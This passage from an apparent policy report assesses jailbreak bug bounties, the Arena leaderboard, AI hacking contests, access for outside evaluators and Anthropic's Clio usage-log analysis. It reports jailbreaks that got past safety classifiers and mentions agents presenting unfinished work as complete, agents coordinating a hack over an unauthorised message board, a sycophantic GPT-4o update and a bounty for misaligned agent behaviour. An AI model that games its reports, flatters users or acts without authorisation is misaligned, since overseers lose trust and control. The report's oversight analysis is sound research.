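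A company can therefore run a large bounty programme that produces almost no evidence about systemic risk. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Google paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million across all its programmes in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. An invitation-only AI event in Tokyo accounted for just over $400,000 of that, or roughly 2%. SecurityWeek put Google's total payments for AI flaws up to the autumn of 2025 at $430,000, nearly all of which came from the Tokyo event if the total includes it.

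OpenAI's public safety bounty covers some failures that could matter at scale, such as hijacked agents and ways for banned users to regain access. A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open a new account the same day.

### Bounties for dangerous jailbreaks

Developers look for the most dangerous jailbreaks through separate programmes, which are mostly private. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. It repeated the exercise in May 2025 with a higher reward (Anthropic, 2025) and has had a standing programme since March 2026 (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026).

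OpenAI's series began in July 2025, when it invited specialists to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed. To win the top reward in any of them, a participant had to find a single prompt that got answers to every question on a fixed list, which had ten questions at first and five for GPT-5.5.

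| Programme | What hunters attacked | Who could enter | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, results published February 2025 | Prototype safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Invited hunters | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, 3–10 February 2025 | Improved safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anyone | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Invited hunters | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
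| OpenAI, from September 2025 | GPT-5 | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, since March 2026 | Its latest and most advanced model | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Accepted applicants | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward, but the announcement did not give the results of the earlier rounds. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a winning entry or the lack of one led to the increase.

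Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bug bounty on a prototype that used separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic doubted it could deploy the system.

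In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version of its classifiers online for a week and let anyone try to get past them on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but the original account places it in this public demonstration. Later classifiers held up better. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak.

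Anthropic's standing programme also lets the company test its own monitoring. Accepted bug hunters get free access to a designated copy of the model with its safeguards. Anthropic therefore knows which traffic comes from people trying to get past the safeguards, and can check how much of it the monitoring flagged. It cannot do this check for real attackers because it never learns how many it missed.

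### What an empty bounty shows

One valid report proves that a safeguard can fail, regardless of who submitted it or how many others tried and gave up, because the developer can reproduce the result. When nobody finds a flaw, however, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on who looked and how hard.

Two hypothetical bug bounty programmes both end without finding a flaw, one after 20 hours of searching and the other after 3,000. As a simplification, assume that each hour has the same small chance of turning up a flaw. If a flaw takes *h* hours to find on average, the chance that *T* hours of searching will miss it is about e^(−*T*/*h*).

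| Average time needed to find the flaw | Chance that 20 hours find nothing | Chance that 3,000 hours find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 14% | Almost zero |
| 100 hours | 82% | Almost zero |
| 1,000 hours | 98% | 5% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.8% | 74% |

The first programme is almost worthless as evidence of safety, because it would usually find nothing even if a competent person could break the safeguard in two or three weeks of full-time work. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only flaws that take less than about seven hours to find. The second rules out flaws that take less than about 1,000 hours, which is a real achievement. But six people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in about a month, and a state weapons programme or a well-funded criminal group could spend far more. If a company announces only "no universal jailbreaks found", readers cannot tell which kind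 of programme it ran.

Hours are also a crude measure of effort. In Anthropic's two-month bounty, the average participant spent about 16 hours. If finding a flaw takes one person 100 hours, with each step building on the last, a crowd of people who each stop after 16 may never find it. Stopping early can also be misleading. If Anthropic had closed the week-long demonstration after five days, it would again have reported that no one had succeeded.

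Bounty hunters are also not a random sample of the people who might attack a model. They heard about the programme, got through the application and thought the reward worth their time. Very few people are good at both jailbreaking and biology, and a bounty may attract none of them. What testers find also depends on how much they know about the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The institute had inside information about the safeguards, which real attackers would not have. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

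A bug bounty is easier than a real attack in some ways. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. A participant who succeeded has therefore not shown that a real attacker would have gone unnoticed.

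The definition of success also needs checking. Anthropic counted 339 participants in the demonstration, out of nearly 14,000 people who tried it, and all 339 had got past at least one of the eight questions. The lack of a universal jailbreak by the fifth day therefore did not mean that the system had refused every dangerous request. Anthropic has good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon takes many steps, but one good answer may be enough for someone who already knows most of those steps.

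If a bug bounty finds no flaws, a developer that wants others to trust that result should publish the number of active hunters, the hours they spent, their relevant experience, the access they had and what counted as a success. Even then, estimating how many flaws remain would require a second, independent search to compare with the first.

### Secrecy, narrow scope and price

Non-disclosure agreements are the most common reason outsiders cannot make this check. Hunters in Anthropic's standing programme may say that it exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, anything about the models they tested, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. The public therefore depends on the companies for the results, and companies have an interest in publishing the flattering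 ones.

Some secrecy is clearly justified, because publishing a working biology jailbreak hands it to attackers, and describing a blocked one may help them find a variant. That is a reason to hide the method, but not to hide how many people looked for jailbreaks, for how long, and how many succeeded. Anthropic published those figures in 2025, and there is no sign that this helped anyone attack Claude. Signatories could also give the AI Office the full details in confidence.

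A narrow scope is harder to defend, because it can exclude harmful flaws that appear in ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it dangerously eager to please. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread online. People hunting for jailbreaks would not have reported this flaw, because it appeared without anyone attacking the model. OpenAI's safety bounty now considers unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, so a similar report might qualify there today, but it would still fall outside the biology bounties.

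This narrowness has some benefits. A fixed list of questions lets a developer grade every attempt the same way and compare one model with the next, and it directs scarce experts to the worst harms. But it is a mistake to treat a result about five biology questions as a result about the whole model.

The size of the payouts is another problem. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw but only $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, which could be more dangerous. A criminal gang might pay more than either sum for a reliable way to make a model help with cyberattacks. Legitimate bounty work also pays poorly. If one of the 183 participants in Anthropic's bounty had won the $15,000 prize, the group's average pay would have been about $5 an hour. Most presumably took part for other reasons as well, such as reputation or curiosity.

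A bounty can be useful even if criminals would pay more. Many researchers would never sell a jailbreak to a gang, but they might not spend a month looking for one unpaid. If a researcher reports a flaw that criminals could also find, the developer can fix it so that criminals cannot use it. Bounties work less well when only attackers have the skill to find the flaw. Someone who wants to build a weapon is not looking for a buyer, so no reward will persuade them to report what they find.

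### Floods of AI-written reports

AI has made it very easy to write a plausible flaw report, and the resulting submissions are disrupting bounties for ordinary software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed Google's reviewers. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* says that Google has promised an update in early 2027, and that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had ended their bounty in January. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub responded to a similar flood by splitting its bounty into a public and a private programme. Intel has also suspended its bounty but has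 not confirmed that AI reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

AI also finds many real flaws, so banning it from bug hunting would be a poor answer. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026, began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, and fixed 966 flaws in September.

Jailbreak bounties are probably less exposed to bogus reports than software bounties are. An engineer may need hours to establish that a claimed software flaw doesn't exist, but a developer can run a claimed jailbreak against its question list automatically. In the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun, but this is a much smaller problem than thousands of bogus reports that people have to read.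 Vetting applicants also reduces the number of reports, but it leaves fewer people searching, so finding no jailbreak is less informative.

### Standard reports, legal protection and shared disclosure

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may have to fill in four different forms and follow four sets of rules, and some of the companies may not want the report at all. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues for a standard flaw report form, legal protection for researchers who submit reports, and disclosure shared across developers. According to Dai and colleagues, the paper also classifies existing disclosure methods and includes a sample reporting workflow.

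The case for a standard form for flaw reports is much the same as for incident reports. Developers can compare flaw reports only if each one gives the exact model version, the steps to reproduce the failure, how often those steps produce it and what harm could follow.

Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard usually means asking for things that the terms of use forbid. A researcher without permission risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to act against people who test in good faith and within its rules. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its old channel for reporting vulnerabilities and sent reporters to its bug bounty instead. In HackerOne's record, the old channel had a "gold standard" safe harbour, but a separate entry for AI safe harbour was blank. The separate entry suggests that HackerOne distinguishes protection for AI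 research from protection for ordinary security research, though the blank does not show that Anthropic refused to protect AI research.

One company's promise also cannot protect a researcher from another company. OpenAI tells bounty hunters who test how its agents connect to outside services to obey those services' terms. The Code separately covers access for independent evaluators and retaliation against them, but most bounty hunters have to rely on each programme's rules.

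Non-disclosure agreements can hinder the sharing of flaws that affect several developers' models. If a hunter in Anthropic's programme discovers that a jailbreak of Claude also works on a rival's model, the hunter needs Anthropic's permission before warning the rival. Flaws in ordinary software are shared through the public CVE catalogue. A public catalogue would suit jailbreaks less well, because an entry detailed enough for other developers to test their models could also help attackers. Developers would probably have to share jailbreak reports confidentially and publish only a summary after the fix.

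Individual companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI now accepts safety reports from the public that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people come across on social media and forums. The field as a whole has moved more slowly. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that AI still has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Such a system would be the natural place to record a jailbreak reported before anyone misused it.

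Dai and colleagues argue that even good flaw disclosure is not enough, because bounties typically resolve each report separately. A developer that fixes twenty jailbreaks one at a time may never notice that all twenty got past the same component.

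## Community evaluations, public leaderboards and outside evaluators

A community evaluation is a test of a model run or judged by outside researchers or the public. These evaluations mostly measure how well a model performs, and anyone can read the scores, whereas bug bounties look for individual flaws and the developer usually keeps the results private. Some are websites where millions of people vote on chatbots' answers, and others are hacking contests that AI agents can enter. The Code also asks signatories to let independent evaluators examine versions of a model that the public never sees.

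### How votes become a rating

The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying the vote.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each AI model a rating *R*, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

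P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

The method can compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as both have been matched against some of the same models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's assumptions. The votes must be a fair sample of each model's performance, and a chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other. Preferences must also be consistent, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

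The gaps between the top models on Arena are now small. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported the standings for 12 to 18 October in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1,525 points, and another Google model was thirtieth with 1,476. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer to the thirtieth model's only about 57% of the time. The margins of error for second and ninth place overlapped.

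### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million comparisons of 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. No academic laboratory tested models privately in that period.

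Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of the same model, and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points. On average, the highest-rated copy will score about 20 points too high. That equals only about three extra votes in a hundred, but it would have lifted the tenth-placed model to second in the October standings.

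Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulation suggested bigger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

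Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It added that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, that any developer could test privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

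Arena is right that the gap between the identical copies was within the noise, but this doesn't refute the criticism, since a developer that keeps only its best score is selecting for noise. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after the selection are free of this bias and will gradually correct the rating. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

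Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

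New votes can't help with monitoring if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one people use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. The ordinary version did much worse when it was entered later, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. This is a more serious problem for monitoring than a few points gained by luck, because the score was for a model that the public did not have.

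### Arena in 2026

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), last updated that September, addresses some of the criticism. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several unreleased versions and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published, with no option to withdraw it.

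Arena has also become a large business whose customers include the companies it ranks. In January LMArena (2026) announced that it had more than 5 million monthly users and earned its revenue from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other companies. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it worked with. By June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and in October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Under the Code's definition, an independent external evaluator cannot depend financially on the signatory. Arena might not meet that definition for a signatory that was one of its biggest customers.

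Its newer rankings rely less on votes between two answers. For AI agents, Arena assigns the main model at random in each session and then follows what happens while the user works. It measures five things:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint
- whether the agent manages to carry out corrections
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
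- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

Because users don't choose the model, differences in these results are likely to come from the model rather than from who uses it. Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks in one week. It found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

In October it added an alignment ranking, which UA.News says covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary version, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

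### Why preference scores say little about systemic risk

Leaderboard votes record which answers users liked, and users can like a dangerous answer. Few visitors ask for help with a pathogen, and hardly any of those who do could tell whether the instructions would work. A model that refuses such a request may well lose the vote to one that complies. Voters may also favor answers that flatter them, so the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 could have raised its preference score.

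The ratings are also purely relative. If every model on the leaderboard became twice as good at finding software flaws, the ratings might not change, because they measure only how models compare with each other. A developer's risk tiers describe what a model can do in absolute terms, so no Arena rating can show that a model has reached one. Dai and colleagues make the related point that Arena's main goal is to compare models, not to produce detailed findings that someone could act on.

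The alignment ranking is more relevant, since an agent that takes unauthorised actions in ordinary work might also do so when more is at stake. But users choose the tasks, and debugging a website seldom gives an agent much reason to escape human control. For systemic risk, a leaderboard is most useful as a cheap way to notice when a model needs further testing. If a new model suddenly jumps ahead in coding, for example, somebody should test whether its hacking has improved too.

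### Hacking contests and hidden ability

A model's performance on a hard task depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions and lets it retry after a failure. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. A developer's team has limited time and may overlook a harness that an outsider would think of.

Outside evaluators have sometimes found models to be far more capable than the original testers did. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Meta's researchers reported success rates of 5% on one type of memory flaw and 24% on another. Project Zero, a security team at Google, later raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the harness. A regulator relying on Meta's figures would have thought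 that models at the time mostly could not carry out these attacks.

Petrov and Volkov's other example is harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may be due to a better model. Earlier testers had reported success rates of up to 40% on InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles, and a team at Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92% after five weeks. Petrov and Volkov attribute both results to GPT-4o, but they cite a 2023 paper for the lower one, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

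Petrov and Volkov wanted to see whether an open contest could do this work more cheaply. They used capture-the-flag contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden string, the flag. In March 2025 they and the training company Hack The Box held a 48-hour contest for people and autonomous AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. They used an agent that Palisade had already built to set the difficulty, aiming for AI to solve about half of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the other six agents each solved 19.

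Effort and results were only loosely related. The top AI team spent about 500 hours building its harness, while another team that solved 19 challenges spent 17 hours. Palisade matched their results with an off-the-shelf coding agent and a suitable prompt. Recruiting was harder than Palisade expected. It invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking, and none accepted, though another came forward uninvited.

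A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much bigger contest. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a later test at a 24-hour university contest and reported it in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* covers NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest between human-only teams and teams that used AI.

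| Contest | Best AI result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 19 of 20 challenges | 20th of 403 registered teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 20 of 62 challenges | 859th, against 8,129 human teams |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 32 of 36 challenges | Best human team solved all 36 |
| University contest, results published February 2026 | 4,900 of 7,700 points | Second place |

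Tang and colleagues used 17 new challenges, so no model could have seen the solutions in its training data. They combined four harnesses with three Claude models. The best combination cost $96.32 to run and beat all but one of the human teams. Harnesses that could plan ahead and interact with other programs did best, but with a weaker model all the harnesses did about equally badly. A good harness can therefore improve results only if the model already has the underlying ability.

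Many of the human participants also used AI models, but they often got less out of them than the autonomous agents did. These participants wrote poor prompts and left out details the model needed. Some complained that the model refused to help on ethical grounds, a problem the autonomous agents did not have in the same way. Casual users' results are therefore a poor guide to what a well-organised attacker could do with a model.

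The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that outsiders have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal greater cyber abilities than pre-release tests had measured. The Code now requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about. An open contest is one way to check whether signatories have done so.

### From contest results to risk tiers

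Contest data can also give an absolute measure of ability, which Arena's ratings cannot. Hack The Box records how long people take to submit the flag after opening a challenge. Petrov and Volkov used these times to find the length of task at which AI agents succeed in half of their attempts. In Cyber Apocalypse, that length was about one hour of work for a typical participant.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organisation METR, cites the contest study and uses the same kind of measure for a sample risk tier. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve half of the challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The one-hour contest result is not directly comparable with this threshold, because many contest participants are not experts. It also dates from March 2025 and is certainly too low for the models of late 2026. But a developer that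 had adopted this tier could repeat the measurement after every major contest to see how close its model was to the threshold.

Low scores need much more caution than high ones. The off-the-shelf agent that solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest solved only 5 of 62 in the second, a week later. The model was no worse, but about two-thirds of the new challenges required contact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed the harness to handle. Results can also depend on when someone checks the scoreboard. In an invitation-only contest in June 2025, Anthropic saw Claude reach fourth place within an hour and finish 39th two days later.

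A high rank doesn't show how much damage a model could do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) criticises contests between people and AI for missing the most important new risk, that an attacker can run many fast agents at once. At the university contest's cost of $96.32 per run, a thousand runs would cost less than $100,000, and no criminal group could hire a thousand skilled hackers for that amount.

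Contests suit risks such as hacking, which has safe practice targets and a clear definition of success, but an open contest in designing pathogens would be reckless. Organisers can also collect examples of bad behaviour instead of measuring skill. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) invited the public to submit reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. The nine cases show that such behaviour occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

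### What the Code offers outside evaluators

Voters and contestants usually have to work with the model as the developer sells it. Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice*, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to more than that, for each systemic risk:

- **The most capable version on the market.** A cheaper version might lack the dangerous ability.
- **Its chains of thought, if available.** These may show whether a model suspected a test or how it arrived at a harmful action.
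- **The version with the fewest safeguards.** If a model refuses to answer, an evaluator can't tell whether it knows the answer. Someone who later gets round the safeguards will find out.

Signatories can provide the access online, on their own premises or hardware, or by letting evaluators download the model. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and may set stricter criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train their models on the test questions or answers without permission, which would spoil the test for later models.

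Signatories do not have to provide any of this access for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must do no better than an accepted reference model on short tests of general and risk-specific abilities. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office.

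The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. But the signatory makes the comparison itself, using quick tests, and the hacking results show how far a quick test can underestimate a model. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for such errors but does not specify how wide. If the reference model later loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another or to treat the newer model as fully covered.

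The Code also bars signatories from suing evaluators or closing their accounts because of their tests or what they publish. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure can let the signatory delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. If an evaluator reported a finding on Monday 1 June 2026, for example, the signatory could normally delay its publication until about 13 July. Participants in Anthropic's private bug bounty have no such right to publish their findings.

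### Access in practice

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that, at the start of 2026, developers typically gave outside evaluators limited access, limited technical information and little time. It also notes that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice. A signatory could therefore give two evaluators access for a week and describe that as adequate. The Code is more specific about the evaluations in a full risk assessment, for which it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.

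*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, so they may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. The ban on retaliation does little to prevent this, because a company that drops a critical evaluator can say it preferred another applicant. Published selection criteria would make this somewhat harder to do. Both papers appeared in January 2026, seven months before the AI Office could enforce the rules, so access may have improved since.

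Signatories can choose to give outside evaluators substantial access, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents coordinating a hack over several days through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. They published it on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

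This inquiry covered one event during internal testing, so it does not show that OpenAI gives evaluators the access that Measure 3.5 requires for models on the market. It also came after the harm. The CyberSecEval 2 case better illustrates the purpose of testing after release, because outsiders changed the estimate of what models could do without waiting for an attack. But Project Zero did that in 2024, before the Code existed, and its work changed a test score rather than a developer's risk tier.

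Wijk and colleagues set a useful precedent in how they reported their access. They stated how long they had spent at OpenAI and that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. If evaluators under the Code also named the model version they tested and said whether they could read its chains of thought, the AI Office could compare signatories without relying on each company's own account.

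## What developers learn from their own usage logs

Outside evaluators choose the tasks they set a model, so even with generous access they do not learn what ordinary users ask it to do. The developer can see this in its usage logs, which record what people type and how the model responds. But a popular product handles far more conversations than any staff could read, and many of them concern private matters such as illnesses, debts or a company's unannounced plans. Developers therefore have AI models read the logs and show staff only the patterns.

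### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described in December 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A small, cheap version of Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
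2. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into groups, often thousands of them. It puts each answer with the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A larger version of Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
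4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, which staff can search or explore as a map. They can colour the map by another feature, for instance to see where Claude refuses most often.

In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in a group about writing social media captions, inside a larger group about digital marketing. An analyst would see the title and size of each group, but not the request.

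Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a developer can afford to process a large share of its traffic.

Anthropic changes the fourth step when it uses Clio to enforce its rules rather than for published research. It keeps the small groups, skips the privacy check on descriptions, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one safety run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Together the conversations revealed coordinated abuse, although none of them broke Anthropic's rules on its own.

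Clio can also show where other safeguards fail. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning conversations were, then compared the scores with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the scores and flags mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Staff could investigate the disagreements, which showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material. A signatory that has to show its safeguards still work could use the same comparison for requests about pathogens or malware.

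### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about subjects such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy was 84%. Part of that drop may come from Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the artificial conversations. The drop is still a problem for safety work, where these conversations matter most.

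These figures cover only topics. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that it did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions in the original tests, and that nobody should cite the accuracy figures to support such results. Identifying what a person is asking for is much easier than judging whether Claude is manipulating them.

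The appendix also describes several ways Clio can exaggerate problems. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and provides no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them. The instructions for writing group titles slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends against using group sizes to measure how common a harm is. It advises sorting every conversation into fixed categories to measure this, then using the groups to understand what each category contains.

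Clio has a more basic limit for monitoring systemic risk. Tamkin and colleagues themselves say it is "not useful" for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If someone asks for help with a pathogen once, in careful language, Clio will probably group that conversation with many others from biology students.

Anthropic has since used the system mostly to study work. Techzine's *How Anthropic’s Claude is actually being used* reports that the company's first Economic Index, in February 2025, drew on more than four million conversations. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of them, although only 3.4% of US workers have such jobs. The study left out companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface (API), so it missed much business use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports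 that a later edition covered one million conversations from February 2026 and included the API. These studies provide some otherwise scarce evidence of which industries use a model, but they do not examine systemic risk.

### Studies of whole populations

Developers have also begun to estimate how often particular harms, or the conditions for them, appear among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) did this for mental health. In two Anthropic studies from early 2026, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* looked at conversations that might undermine a person's judgement, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* looked at how much freedom people give AI agents. Outside researchers then used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for the work described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*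 (2026).

| Study | What it examined | Main estimates | Bearing on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health, October 2025 | ChatGPT's weekly users; no sample size in the announcement | Possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, explicit signs of suicidal planning in 0.15%, heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% | Mainly harm to individuals |
| Anthropic, disempowerment, January 2026 | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations | Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, value judgements in 1 in 2,100, actions in 1 in 6,000 | Partly relevant to harmful manipulation |
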